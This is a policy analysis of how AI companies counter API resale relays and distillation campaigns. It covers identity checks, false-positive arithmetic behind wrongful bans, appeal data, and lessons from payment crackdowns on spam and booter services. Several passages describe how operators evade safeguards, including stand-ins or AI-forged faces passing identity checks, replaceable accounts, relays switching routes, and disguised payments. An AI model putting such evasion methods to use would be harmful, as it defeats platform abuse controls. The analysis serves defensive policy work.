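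In June 2026 the US government began deciding who could use some AI models. It barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline. A company that doesn't know its users' nationality can obey such an order only by cutting off everyone, which may be why Anthropic took the models offline. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said it should not become the norm. The government has since lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5.

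### When someone else takes the check

Qian reports that businesses supplying accounts to relays get past identity checks in two ways, which closely match the two used against banks. Some use AI to forge documents and imitate a live face. Others pay people from lower-income countries in Africa or Latin America to take the check for them, though her evidence is too informal to show how common this is. She also cites a better-documented precedent from Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned irises to prove that each user was a different person. Traders sold scans from Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30.

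An identity check can raise the price of an account, link accounts to one person, deter people who fear prosecution, and help investigators afterwards. Using a stand-in to pass the check weakens each of these effects to a different degree.

Identity checks still raise the price of an account, because stand-ins and the agents who recruit them want payment. If each stand-in cost $30, the 25,000 accounts in the campaign that Anthropic described in June would have cost an extra $750,000. That is more than half of the $1.4 million that the campaign's 28.8 million exchanges would cost at Fable's list price if they were short requests. A laboratory that bought its exchanges at a discount through a relay could spend more on stand-ins than on the exchanges.

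Identity checks can still link some accounts when an operator uses stand-ins to pass them. If the same person's face appears on fifty accounts, the company can close all fifty, so the operator needs a new stand-in for each account or small group of accounts. OpenAI's limit of one account or organisation per person has this effect. But the checks can't link accounts that use different stand-ins, even if one operator controls them all. The company still has to find those links from payments, timing and requests.

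Identity checks mostly fail to deter an operator who uses a stand-in, because the account is in the stand-in's name and the operator may live in another country and never meet that person. Police could warn or prosecute stand-ins, as they do with money mules, which might make them harder to recruit. But this would also punish people who sold the use of their faces because they were poor and who may not have known the purpose.

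Investigators still get a real name, which may lead them to a recruiter and then to the operator. Following that trail takes time and cooperation between countries, so it is more useful against a large organised trade than against an attack in progress. A forged or invented identity gives them less, though a reused photograph or document template can link several accounts.

An attack on South Korean financial firms in 2026 shows that verifying a customer's name may add little. The hacker stole data on roughly 68,000 people and used an open-source attack tool and a commercial Claude product. The security company CrowdStrike traced him through files he had left exposed on the internet, including his AI chat histories. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) argues that an identity register would not have identified him any better. A verified name might have helped, since CrowdStrike had only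 moderate confidence in its identification. But CrowdStrike thinks he may live in the Chinese province of Guangdong, where Anthropic does not sell access. If he does, the name on the account could easily have been someone else's.

### The cost in privacy

Identity checks create collections of passports and photographs that criminals can use to open accounts elsewhere, and people can't replace a face the way they can replace a stolen password. AI users often discuss their health, work or politics, so a record that connects names to accounts is especially sensitive. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had reached a contractor's systems and may have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of those users had submitted the documents to appeal a decision about their age. Anthropic's check of flagged accounts is similar, because users hand over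 documents to keep their accounts.

*How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* (Geudens, 2026) argues that governments force people to surrender the information that security experts tell them to protect. Its main example is the theft of data on 1.2 million people in Belgium from a company that served municipal recycling centres. The theft shows the danger of storing many people's data in one place, but the data did not come from a bank's KYC checks. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that the GAO has raised a similar concern about identity data accumulating at a few vendors.

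Anthropic replies that Persona holds the images, that Anthropic views them only when necessary, such as for an appeal, and that neither company may use them for marketing or to train Claude. These limits reduce the number of people who see the data, but they don't protect it if someone breaks into Persona, and Anthropic will still disclose it where the law requires.

Another reply is a technical proposal in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), under which a trusted institution would check each person once and issue a digital credential. The holder could then prove to any website, without revealing a name, that they are a real person with only one account there. The credential would raise the price of accounts and limit how many each person can open, but it would not deter anyone through fear of prosecution or help investigators identify anyone. Paying a stand-in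 to pass an identity check already defeats most of that deterrence, so a company might lose little by not collecting its ordinary customers' names. People could still sell their credentials, but each sale would supply only one account per website.

Stand-ins, who pass identity checks for other people, take the greatest risk. Qian points out that someone can reuse facial data collected for a Claude account to open a fraudulent bank account, and the stand-in may be liable for the debt. Stricter checks would increase the demand for such data.

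### Checking everyone or only some customers

A company could check every customer, only those it suspects, or only those who ask for dangerous capabilities. Checking only suspects spares most honest users, but it also lets an operator abandon an account when the company asks for identification. For example, if a new account costs $5 and hiring a stand-in to pass the check costs $30, and the company asks before the account has done any useful work, replacing the account costs the operator $25 less than passing the check.

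| Share of the operator's accounts that the company checks | Cost per usable account if the operator abandons checked ones | Cost if the operator pays stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.56 | $8 |
| 50% | $10 | $20 |
| 80% | $25 | $29 |
| 90% | $50 | $32 |
| 100% | No usable accounts | $35 |

With these invented prices, the operator is better off abandoning checked accounts unless the company checks more than five in six accounts. Below that level, an identity check affects the operator the same way a ban does. But it is gentler than a ban for honest users whom the company flags by mistake, because most of them can pass.

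Checking everyone's identity would force operators to pay for stand-ins or forgeries and make free credits less profitable to collect. It would also require documents from everyone who uses the API to build a website or do research, including people who have no acceptable ID. The company would have to automate nearly all of the checks. Spending ten minutes on each of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 would have taken staff 1.9 million hours, or about 1,900 people working full time for those six months. Stand-ins can pass an automated check of a document and a face.

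Checks for dangerous capabilities involve far fewer people, so staff can contact references and ask whether the work makes sense. The public also has to disclose less, and security professionals who apply can get access in return. Where a few answers could do great harm, this is the better use of identity checks. It works only if the safeguards on the public model hold, because someone who can get the same answer from Fable has no need to pose as a laboratory.

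Vetting of this kind does nothing to stop most distillation, because the laboratories mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding and long tasks, which Anthropic sells to the public. A cheap check on every account that reaches a high level of use would be more effective against them than a thorough check on a few hundred security firms. Most honest customers with small accounts would never have to complete it, and an operator could avoid it only by spreading the same work over many more accounts.

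## How often are legitimate users punished?

When abusers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest accounts than abusive ones. AI companies publish too little to show how many honest customers they ban. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, and the real number of mistakes was probably higher.

### The arithmetic of rare offenders

Suppose 100 of a company's million accounts are abusive, and its detector catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It flags 95 abusers and about 1,000 honest customers, so fewer than one in ten flagged accounts is abusive.

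Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on three numbers. If π is the share of accounts that are abusive (the base rate), *s* is the share of abusive accounts that the detector flags and *q* is the share of honest accounts that it flags, then, as *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) sets out:

precision = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*q*)

If 10,000 of the million accounts were abusers instead of 100, 91 percent of the accounts flagged by the same detector would be abusers. Twitter's mass suspension affected few real users partly because there were several million fake accounts to find.

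*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, calculates how selective a flag has to be. If 1 percent of people are offenders, a flag is right half the time only if the detector flags offenders at 99 times the rate it flags everyone else. With one abuser in 10,000 accounts, the ratio has to be 9,999, but the detector in the example has a ratio of 950.

Requiring a second signal can spare most of the honest customers who are flagged. Suppose the company checks the flagged accounts for a payment card linked to an earlier ban, and finds one on 95 percent of abusive accounts and 1 percent of honest ones. About 90 abusers and 10 honest customers have both signals, so if the company acts only on accounts with both, about 90 percent of the accounts it punishes are abusive. It also misses about ten abusers, compared with five when it uses the first signal alone.

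Requiring a second signal works only if the signals are independent. A legitimate customer who has just moved abroad may have both an unusual network address and a foreign card. If half of the 1,000 wrongly flagged customers also had the second signal, precision would be only 15 percent.

Adding detectors can increase false alarms. *Fusion Under Component Failure* tested detectors of AI-generated images and found that a combination of them wrongly flagged 9.4 times as many real images as one detector did. As a result, if 1 percent of images were AI-generated, only 13 percent of the combination's alerts would be correct, compared with 57 percent of the single detector's.

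A detector can score well on standard tests and still produce mostly false alerts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector that, given one attacked and one harmless session, ranked the attacked one as more suspicious 88 percent of the time. When 2 percent of sessions were attacks, it produced 12 false alerts for every true one. About 12 percent of its alerts were correct when the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 4 percent were correct when the harmless sessions were all difficult cases. For an AI company, the difficult cases are customers such as security testers and virologists, who probably face more false alarms than other customers.

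### Mistakes by banks and platforms

The research firm Javelin estimated in 2015 that about 15 percent of American cardholders had a legitimate payment refused in a year. It put the total value of these payments at $118 billion, about 13 times the value of card fraud. The comparison exaggerates the harm, because many of those customers probably paid another way.

Losing a bank account is more serious. Banks sometimes close or refuse accounts for a whole class of customers, a practice known as de-risking, because checking each one costs more than the business is worth. The GAO estimated in a 2018 report that 80 percent of banks near the US border with Mexico limited or did not offer accounts to some types of customer they considered high-risk for money laundering.

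Anthropic's regional rules also exclude whole groups of people, whether or not they have misused Claude. The rules bar employees of companies registered in an unsupported country, even those who work where Claude is available, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026). An accountant in Serbia who works for a Russian retailer, for example, would lose access.

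Social platforms have published the most data on mistakes, because European law requires it. In two years, users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions about their content or accounts, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, or about 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so the error rate among all decisions is probably much lower. But 50 million is still a lot of mistakes, and some people with a good case will not have appealed.

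In July 2026 many users blamed Meta's automated moderation for wrongful bans. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple who taught English to nearly a million followers until Meta closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Meta rejected their appeal a week later and allowed no further review. The founder of a Juneteenth organisation lost her accounts for alleged child abuse material after hackers had taken control of the accounts. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking for explanations and human review.

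Meta replied that older tools had banned the five accounts raised in a *New York Times* investigation, and that its new AI tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff. If older tools were responsible, those cases are poor evidence against the new system. But Meta's figure only compares the new tools with staff, so we can't tell from it how many mistakes either makes.

### What AI companies publish about their mistakes

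Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and later transparency pages give the company's totals from 2024 onward. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* quotes the appeal figures for late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
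| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Between the last two periods, bans rose eightfold and reversals rose 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain the change. It may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them.

Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal, or about one in 270 of all its bans. If customers who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans were mistakes. The true number is probably lower, because an abuser with spare accounts has little reason to appeal. The figures combine all of Anthropic's services, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate for API customers alone.

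OpenAI's record is thinner. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts government requests and child-safety reports but gives no overall totals for bans or appeals.

### Bans after showing a Russian passport

In October 2026, several Claude users with Russian passports reported that Anthropic had closed their accounts right after an identity check. One said he lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available, on a four-year visa, and had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Others wrote from Georgia and Armenia. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected the users' own reports from Reddit, X and Telegram. Anthropic had not commented on them.

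One user published what he said was Anthropic's explanation. It mentioned "a large number of signals" that staff had reviewed, but did not name the rule he had broken. Tech Times UK notes that nobody has independently verified that the message is authentic.

Nationality may have played no part in these bans. Anthropic's policy does not mention it, and some users with Chinese passports passed the same check, although EconoTimes reports that one user passed in October and lost the account after a second check in November. Some of the banned users might work for Russian companies or have used Claude from Russia. Many of the signals may also have had one innocent cause. A recent emigrant could have a Russian passport, a Russian phone number and a history of logging in from Russia, and a system that treated these as independent evidence would greatly overestimate the chance of a violation.

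### When an account carries a business

Someone whose card is refused can usually try another, but losing an email account may also mean losing the way to reset passwords for a bank, a tax office and dozens of other services. An AI account can matter as much to a company, because it may hold the staff's past work, and a product that customers have paid for may depend on it.

In April 2026 Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at Belo, a financial technology firm, for about 15 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that the suspension notice named no specific rule and that the firm could appeal only through an online form. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) classifies the suspension as a false positive because Anthropic restored access. This inference is reasonable but not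 conclusive, since a company might also restore access to end bad publicity.

In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a user reports that a 110-person agricultural technology company lost its Claude team plan. The company's separate API account kept working and it received a renewal bill, but its administrators could no longer log in to see what they were paying for. The user wondered whether conversations about fertiliser had caused the ban. In *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, an OpenAI customer complains that a business banned without warning can also lose its prepaid credits and its customers' stored data. Neither story has outside confirmation.

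### Banning a developer for what its users did

A developer can lose access because of what its users upload. Alvarez (2025), in *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, reports that Microsoft's cloud blocked all of a study platform's access to OpenAI's models. He suspected the cause was medical students uploading material with explicit anatomical terms, and had expected the service to refuse only those requests. This is Alvarez's own account, and Microsoft may have had another reason.

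Large apps are especially exposed to false flags. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest users, an app with 1,000 honest users has a 63 percent chance of having at least one flagged. With 5,000 honest users, the chance is more than 99 percent. A company that closed a developer's account after one flagged user would eventually close the accounts of most successful apps.

OpenAI lets developers attach a **safety identifier** to each request, a code that distinguishes end users without revealing their names. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a developer that doesn't supply these identifiers can lose access to the models concerned for its whole organisation if OpenAI detects suspicious hacking activity. If the developer supplies them, OpenAI can suspend only the user responsible, after warnings and human review. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes passing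 such codes to Anthropic and Meta as well.

Identifiers protect the developer better than they protect the user. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a student blocked by mistake may be unable to regain access. Identifiers also depend on the developer's honesty, because a relay can assign any identifier to any customer.

### Penalties that match the evidence

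A weak flag can still justify a mild response. In the opening example, the company interrupts about 10.5 honest customers for each abuser it finds. Acting on the flag is therefore worthwhile only if the harm prevented per abuser is more than 10.5 times the harm done to each honest customer. A few seconds' delay easily meets that condition, but a ban that stops a company's work for a day often will not. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same point about calls from impostors, where a company can accept more false alarms when it checks with the customer before a large transfer than when it blocks routine calls. Checking only before large transfers also raises the base rate of fraud among the calls checked, which improves precision.

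OpenAI's safeguards against biological and chemical misuse follow this approach. The company may first delay an answer while it runs more checks. An organisation that repeatedly reaches a high risk level gets an error and a warning email, and usually has seven days to stop the requests before it loses access to the model. That is long enough for an honest developer to find a troublesome user, but far too slow to stop an attack in progress. For hacking, OpenAI can send a suspicious request to a different model, and users can verify their identity to keep the stronger one, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

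### Reasons and appeals

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a company that suspends an account must give its reasons by the time the suspension starts. Users of online platforms can then complain to the platform, which may not decide the complaint by software alone. They can also take the dispute to an independent body.

Independent review works only if the platform supplies the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says the centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but got the material it needed in fewer than 150 of them. It overturned the suspension in 35 percent of those. In most of the other cases it had to rule for the user by default, and its rulings are not binding. A similar problem would arise when AI companies do not keep a customer's traffic, because a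 reviewer would have little to read.

API customers can't rely on even these protections. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function and a few other services, but not the API, and Anthropic's report is similarly limited. In April 2026, the European Commission was considering stricter duties for ChatGPT as a large search engine, according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026). Those duties would not obviously help a banned developer.

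AI companies could offer human review without a law requiring it. If an employee spent 15 minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals Anthropic received in six months, the work would take about 100 full-time staff. Anthropic already has a team that handles appeals. But for a business that is losing customers by the hour, speed matters as much as human review, and Anthropic warns of slow replies.

The main objection to giving reasons is that abusers learn from them what to change. The laboratory that sent Claude more than twelve thousand trial requests was looking for this information, and an explanation of each block would have saved it work. The EU law partly addresses this objection by not requiring explanations to senders of deceptive, high-volume commercial content.

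A company can name the rule it believes a customer broke without revealing how it detected the breach. If it says "We believe you are reselling access," an honest customer can respond with contracts and invoices. Saying "your card matches forty other accounts" would show a reseller how to avoid detection by changing cards. OpenAI already returns a specific error code when it blocks a request over hacking, so it evidently considers this much disclosure safe. Even without an explanation, an abuser with fifty accounts can learn a good deal by comparing which ones get blocked. An honest customer usually has only one account and, if given no reason, has nothing to correct or dispute.

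## Which part of the abuse business is hardest to replace?

In the spam trade, the hardest part to replace was the bank that collected customers' card payments. Finding a new bank could take weeks, while a new domain cost less than a dollar. In late 2011, a software company used this weakness to shut down much of the online trade in counterfeit software. The trade in access to AI models depends most on the models, the cloud companies that also sell them, and payment apps that Chinese companies control.

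### From a spam message to a bank

Most spammers who advertise goods work for a sales programme, a business that runs the online shop, takes the payment, ships the goods and gives the spammer a commission of 30 to 50 percent. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced this business from the spam message to the payment. Between August and October 2010, its researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam and identified 45 programmes that sold medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software.

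A single sale of Viagra advertised by spam involved many suppliers. A botnet sent the message, which linked to a domain registered in Russia nine days earlier. The shop ran on a server in Brazil, the payment page was in Turkey, and the bank that collected the money was in Azerbaijan. The tablets arrived from Chennai, India, ten days later.

To identify the banks, the researchers attempted 120 purchases. Banks authorised 76 of the payments, and the researchers' card issuer could see which bank collected each one. Only 13 banks collected the payments, and three of them served the programmes behind more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods. The 95 percent estimate assumes that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, but the researchers found only two exceptions.

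Domain registration was concentrated too, with a single Russian company registering almost 40 percent of the advertised domains. But sellers could switch to about 900 other companies, and domains cost less than $1 each in bulk. Hosting was also cheap, since criminals sold access to hijacked computers in Asia for $5 to $10 per thousand. Few banks, by contrast, would knowingly serve these sellers. Opening an account at one of those banks took days or weeks of checks, and even middlemen who advertised quick accounts needed at least five days.

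Levchenko and colleagues proposed judging a disruption by the cost of a substitute plus the sales lost while the seller looks for one. A seller who loses a bank can also lose money the bank is holding. As McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, explain, banks commonly kept 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover disputed payments. These invented figures are for a seller with $10,000 of sales a day:

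| Invented example | Loses a domain | Loses a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a substitute | $1 | $1,000 |
| Sales lost | $70 (ten minutes) | $140,000 (two weeks) |
| Money the bank keeps | $0 | $180,000 (10% of 180 days' sales) |
| Total | $71 | $321,000 |

Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the main study. Many programmes still used the same bank, and most of the others had switched to one the researchers had already seen. Only one new bank appeared, which supports the view that sellers had few alternatives.

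The researchers proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers. A modest number of test purchases could keep the list of those banks up to date. American banks could add a bank to the list faster than a seller could open a new account, and they had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way.

### What happened after a complaint

Card networks and brand owners soon tried a version of this, aimed at sellers' individual accounts. In June 2011 Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk and toughened its fines for banks that broke its rules. Brand owners also gained a faster way to complain, by buying something from a suspect site and reporting it to the card network. The network would then find the bank that had collected the payment and tell it to act or face a fine.

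McCoy and colleagues tracked the results with test purchases over two years. Of 676 attempts, 429 succeeded, covering 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 counterfeit software programmes. They also obtained data on about 170 complaints. Whenever a seller's account stopped working, they recorded what happened to their next purchase from the same programme.

| Next purchase | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint | Pharmacy, no complaint | Pharmacy, complaint |
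|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 41% | 13% | 35% | 9% |
| Went through another bank | 41% | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| No purchase succeeded | 18% | 38% | 18% | 13% |
| Number of accounts | 44 | 16 | 141 | 32 |

Across all programmes, 11 percent of the next purchases went through the same bank after a complaint, compared with 36 percent without one. Complaints therefore forced sellers to look for a new bank, but most found one. The share with no further successful purchases was 21 percent after a complaint and 18 percent without, a difference that could easily be chance.

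These figures cover only accounts that had already stopped working, for whatever reason. They therefore leave out the main effect of a complaint, which was to close the account, nearly always within 30 days. Even a seller who found another bank could forfeit the money the old bank was holding, in many cases more than $1 million.

The overall failure rate also combines two trades with very different results. After a complaint, software sellers failed to recover three times as often as pharmacies, although the software figure is based on only 16 accounts. Other evidence also suggests that software sellers had more trouble recovering. In November 2011, one software programme told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards, a user of a Russian-language forum reported that every software programme had closed.

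McCoy and colleagues attribute this to one software company complaining about all the programmes and following each one to every new account. A bank that accepted one of these sellers could expect trouble almost immediately, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had little reason to take them. Complaints about pharmacies were less comprehensive, and a pharmacy that lost one bank could often find another that would leave it alone for a while.

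The software company was also lucky that a Latvian bank handling some of the payments ran into a banking crisis in the same month. Pharmacies were bigger and more profitable than software sellers, so they could better afford to keep looking for new accounts. The study can't separate these causes from the effect of the company's persistence, but that persistence explains why new accounts kept failing after the first ones closed.

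### How the survivors adapted

Two programmes that sold counterfeit software survived by removing the complaining company's products from their shops. They still sold counterfeits of other brands, whose owners were not complaining. Some pharmacies similarly replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions, which many customers would not have recognised.

Many pharmacies also disguised their payments. Every card payment carries a code for the seller's type of business. The share of pharmacy payments with the wrong code rose from about 10 percent in 2010 to close to 70 percent in the last two months of the study, when the payments appeared to come from grocers or cosmetics shops. One software seller ran its payments through a Spanish car rental agency. Disguised accounts were less stable than honestly labeled accounts at a tolerant bank, because the disguise broke the card networks' rules regardless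 of the product. Many banks closed such accounts as soon as they learned of them, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

Other pharmacies tried to keep out test buyers by asking new customers for photo identification or a prescription. This also drove away real customers, and sales fell. One spammer said only about 10 percent of his orders now went through, and another complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

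Neither study measured whether people received less spam. Cutting off counterfeit sellers' payments did not end spam, which still makes up almost half of all email, but much of today's spam makes money in other ways.

### The attack services that lost PayPal

Payment companies also acted against websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic to knock it offline. Subscriptions cost a few dollars a month, and many customers were teenagers. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) describes how researchers watched 23 of these services for about six weeks in 2014 and then reported their accounts to PayPal. PayPal investigated and froze the accounts and the money in them.

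The average PayPal account lasted 7.8 days before PayPal acted and 3.1 days afterwards. The share of services that could take PayPal on a given day fell from 70–80 percent to 10–30 percent. Seven services closed, and most of the rest turned to Bitcoin or other payment methods. Many kept opening PayPal accounts despite repeatedly losing the money in them, which suggests that the alternatives brought in fewer customers.

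Leaked records from one of the largest services confirm this. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), the service's revenue fell from more than $42,000 a month to just over $20,000 in its last full month. In August 2015, its PayPal payments were $12,458 below their recent average and its Bitcoin payments were $6,360 above theirs, so Bitcoin replaced only about half of the lost money. The number of attacks fell by 40 percent. Using the same records, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy found in *Undermining Cybercrime* that customers who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

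Police later tried seizing the services' domains, which were much easier to replace. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines the seizure of 49 domains in December 2022. More than half of the sites returned, typically within a day, though with 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent, but the effect lasted about six weeks at most. A second round of seizures five months later had little effect.

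The evidence does not show that payment controls worked twice as well as seizures or lasted longer, because the PayPal figures come from one service and its lost customers may have gone to a rival. The trade also continued after both interventions. By the time of the seizures, these services had largely moved to cryptocurrency, and their newer customers were presumably willing to use it.

### The links in API abuse

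The same test can be applied to a relay, which needs accounts and a model to sell, and a way to charge its customers.

| Link | How easily can a relay replace it? | Who could cut it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Easily, from suppliers with stock | AI and cloud companies |
| Phone numbers | Easily, for about 26 cents per American verification | Phone companies and governments |
| Cards | Unknown | Card issuers and AI companies |
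| Identities | Fairly easily, with forgeries or paid stand-ins | AI companies and police |
| Relay software | Easily, at no cost | Almost nobody |
| Chinese payment apps | With difficulty, though some customers can use cryptocurrency | The apps' owners and the Chinese government |
| Cloud resale | With difficulty if all the cloud companies act | Cloud companies |
| The model | Only with another model, often a weaker one | The AI company |

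**Payment apps** are the closest equivalent to the spammers' banks, but the United States has much less power over them. Spam-advertised shops sold mainly to Western customers, so Visa could cut off their income. Most relay customers are in China and pay through WeChat or Alipay. The Chinese authorities could act, since relays break Chinese rules, but they seldom seem to. Levchenko and colleagues described a similar problem with the spammers' banks. Some were in countries where the sales may have been legal and where people saw the complaints as Western protectionism.

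Relays also have another way to take payment. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that 40 of 100 relays accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has an interest in the subject. Its survey did not measure how many customers pay with cryptocurrency. If relay customers are like the ones who rented attacks, many would stop buying rather than change how they pay.

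**Payment cards** matter because someone has to pay the AI company. The AI company is the seller here, and the first digits of a card number identify the bank that issued it. If a few banks issued most of the cards on abusive accounts, the company could refuse those banks' cards or delay high-volume use, as Google did with the phone companies that account sellers relied on. AI companies have not published figures showing whether the cards are this concentrated. Stolen cards probably are not, because thieves take them from customers of many banks.

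An AI company could also copy the banks' practice of holding back money. Suppose it required a $100 deposit before allowing heavy use of a new account, refunded it after 90 days, and kept it if the account proved fraudulent. An operator who lost 25,000 accounts would forfeit $2.5 million, far more than the accounts are likely to cost. But someone paying with stolen cards would lose none of their own money, and a customer banned by mistake would lose the deposit as well as access until an appeal succeeded.

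**Cloud resale** is scarce in a different way, because only a few large cloud companies offer the leading American models, and American law applies to them. But a laboratory can replace one of these companies with another, or with a relay or an aggregator, which sells access to many models through one service. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that some aggregators automatically hide information about the user, and that the laboratories' software switches routes when one fails. Closing one route therefore achieves little unless the companies that control the others act too.

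The model is the hardest link to replace, because no relay can make its own Claude. But an AI company can't withhold a model from abusers until it identifies their accounts, and those accounts are easy to replace. It can change what every customer receives without identifying anyone, as Anthropic does by summarizing Claude's reasoning.

### Test purchases from relays

McCoy and colleagues needed help from card issuers to learn which bank served a seller. An AI company could investigate a relay without outside help by buying access, sending a request with a distinctive phrase, and looking for the account it came through. At Fable's list price, 50 short requests through each of 100 relays would cost about $250.

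The company could not find every account through test purchases, since a single relay may control thousands. But it would know that each account it found belonged to a relay. It could then look for other accounts with the same registration patterns or cards, as researchers did with the fake Twitter accounts they bought. The purchases might also show whether many relays share a few account suppliers. If they do, those suppliers would be better targets than the relays, which are small, numerous and mostly anonymous.

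Relays could respond as the pharmacies did, by vetting new customers. That would cost them sales, especially since many of their customers came to avoid identity checks. They could also send some requests to a different model, and a test request diverted this way would never reach the company. But a relay that did this often enough to hide its accounts would be cheating its customers.

The software company also benefited from complaining about every seller. An AI company that complained about every relay would need to repeat its purchases often, because a replacement can be running within hours. Even then, it could protect only its own models. Two counterfeit software shops survived by dropping one brand, and a relay that lost Claude could likewise keep selling other companies' models.

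### Sharing what AI companies know

AI companies can make switching harder by telling each other about the operators they catch. Suppose an operator uses five companies, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of detecting it. There is a 97 percent chance that at least one will detect it, and if that company warns the others, they can all investigate. The real gain would be smaller, since an operator careful enough to evade one company's monitoring is probably better than average at evading the others'.

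Sharing can also spread mistakes. If each of the five companies wrongly flags a different 0.1 percent of honest customers, about 0.5 percent of those who use all five will have a flag somewhere. If every company banned anyone another had flagged, one error could cut a customer off from all the leading models. A shared warning is therefore a good reason to investigate an account, but not to close it automatically. Companies could also start by sharing information that identifies few honest people, such as the registration patterns of a known relay.

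AI companies already share some of what they find, as OpenAI did with its tip about Kenya. But they have not published how many accounts such tips expose or how quickly companies act on them, so it is hard to judge whether their cooperation is more like the persistent campaign against software sellers or the less consistent one against pharmacies.

### What Washington has done

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, sent US department heads a memo about distillation. It accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of running coordinated distillation campaigns through proxy accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The government promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and develop best practices, and explore ways to hold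 those responsible to account.

Uren mocked the last promise as a commitment to explore measures without taking any. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, was more favourable but also called for specific penalties. The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would go further. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess distillation attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would give it the power to impose sanctions on them.

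Reuters reported that the government was preparing in June to add more than 100 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to listed firms. According to Uren, the government held back to avoid worsening relations with China.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI publicly alleged in an advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the advisory also lists the models each company targeted. The advisory gives AI companies a common account of the methods to look for, but naming a company imposes no penalty, and publishing British banks' fraud records had little effect by itself.

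### Can governments break the market?

Uren expects relays to adapt to anything short of an outright ban. He notes that the export controls the government briefly placed on Anthropic's strongest models in June would probably have stopped Chinese distillation of those models, but only by cutting off nearly everyone else too. He also thinks the United States lacks the leverage to do much about the Chinese AI industry.

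Feldman, Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao took the opposite view in November, arguing that Washington has the tools to go after the resellers. The decision not to list 100 companies in June is consistent with this, because the government had a tool and chose not to use it. The decision also supports Uren's doubts about whether the government is willing to accept the harm to its relations with China.

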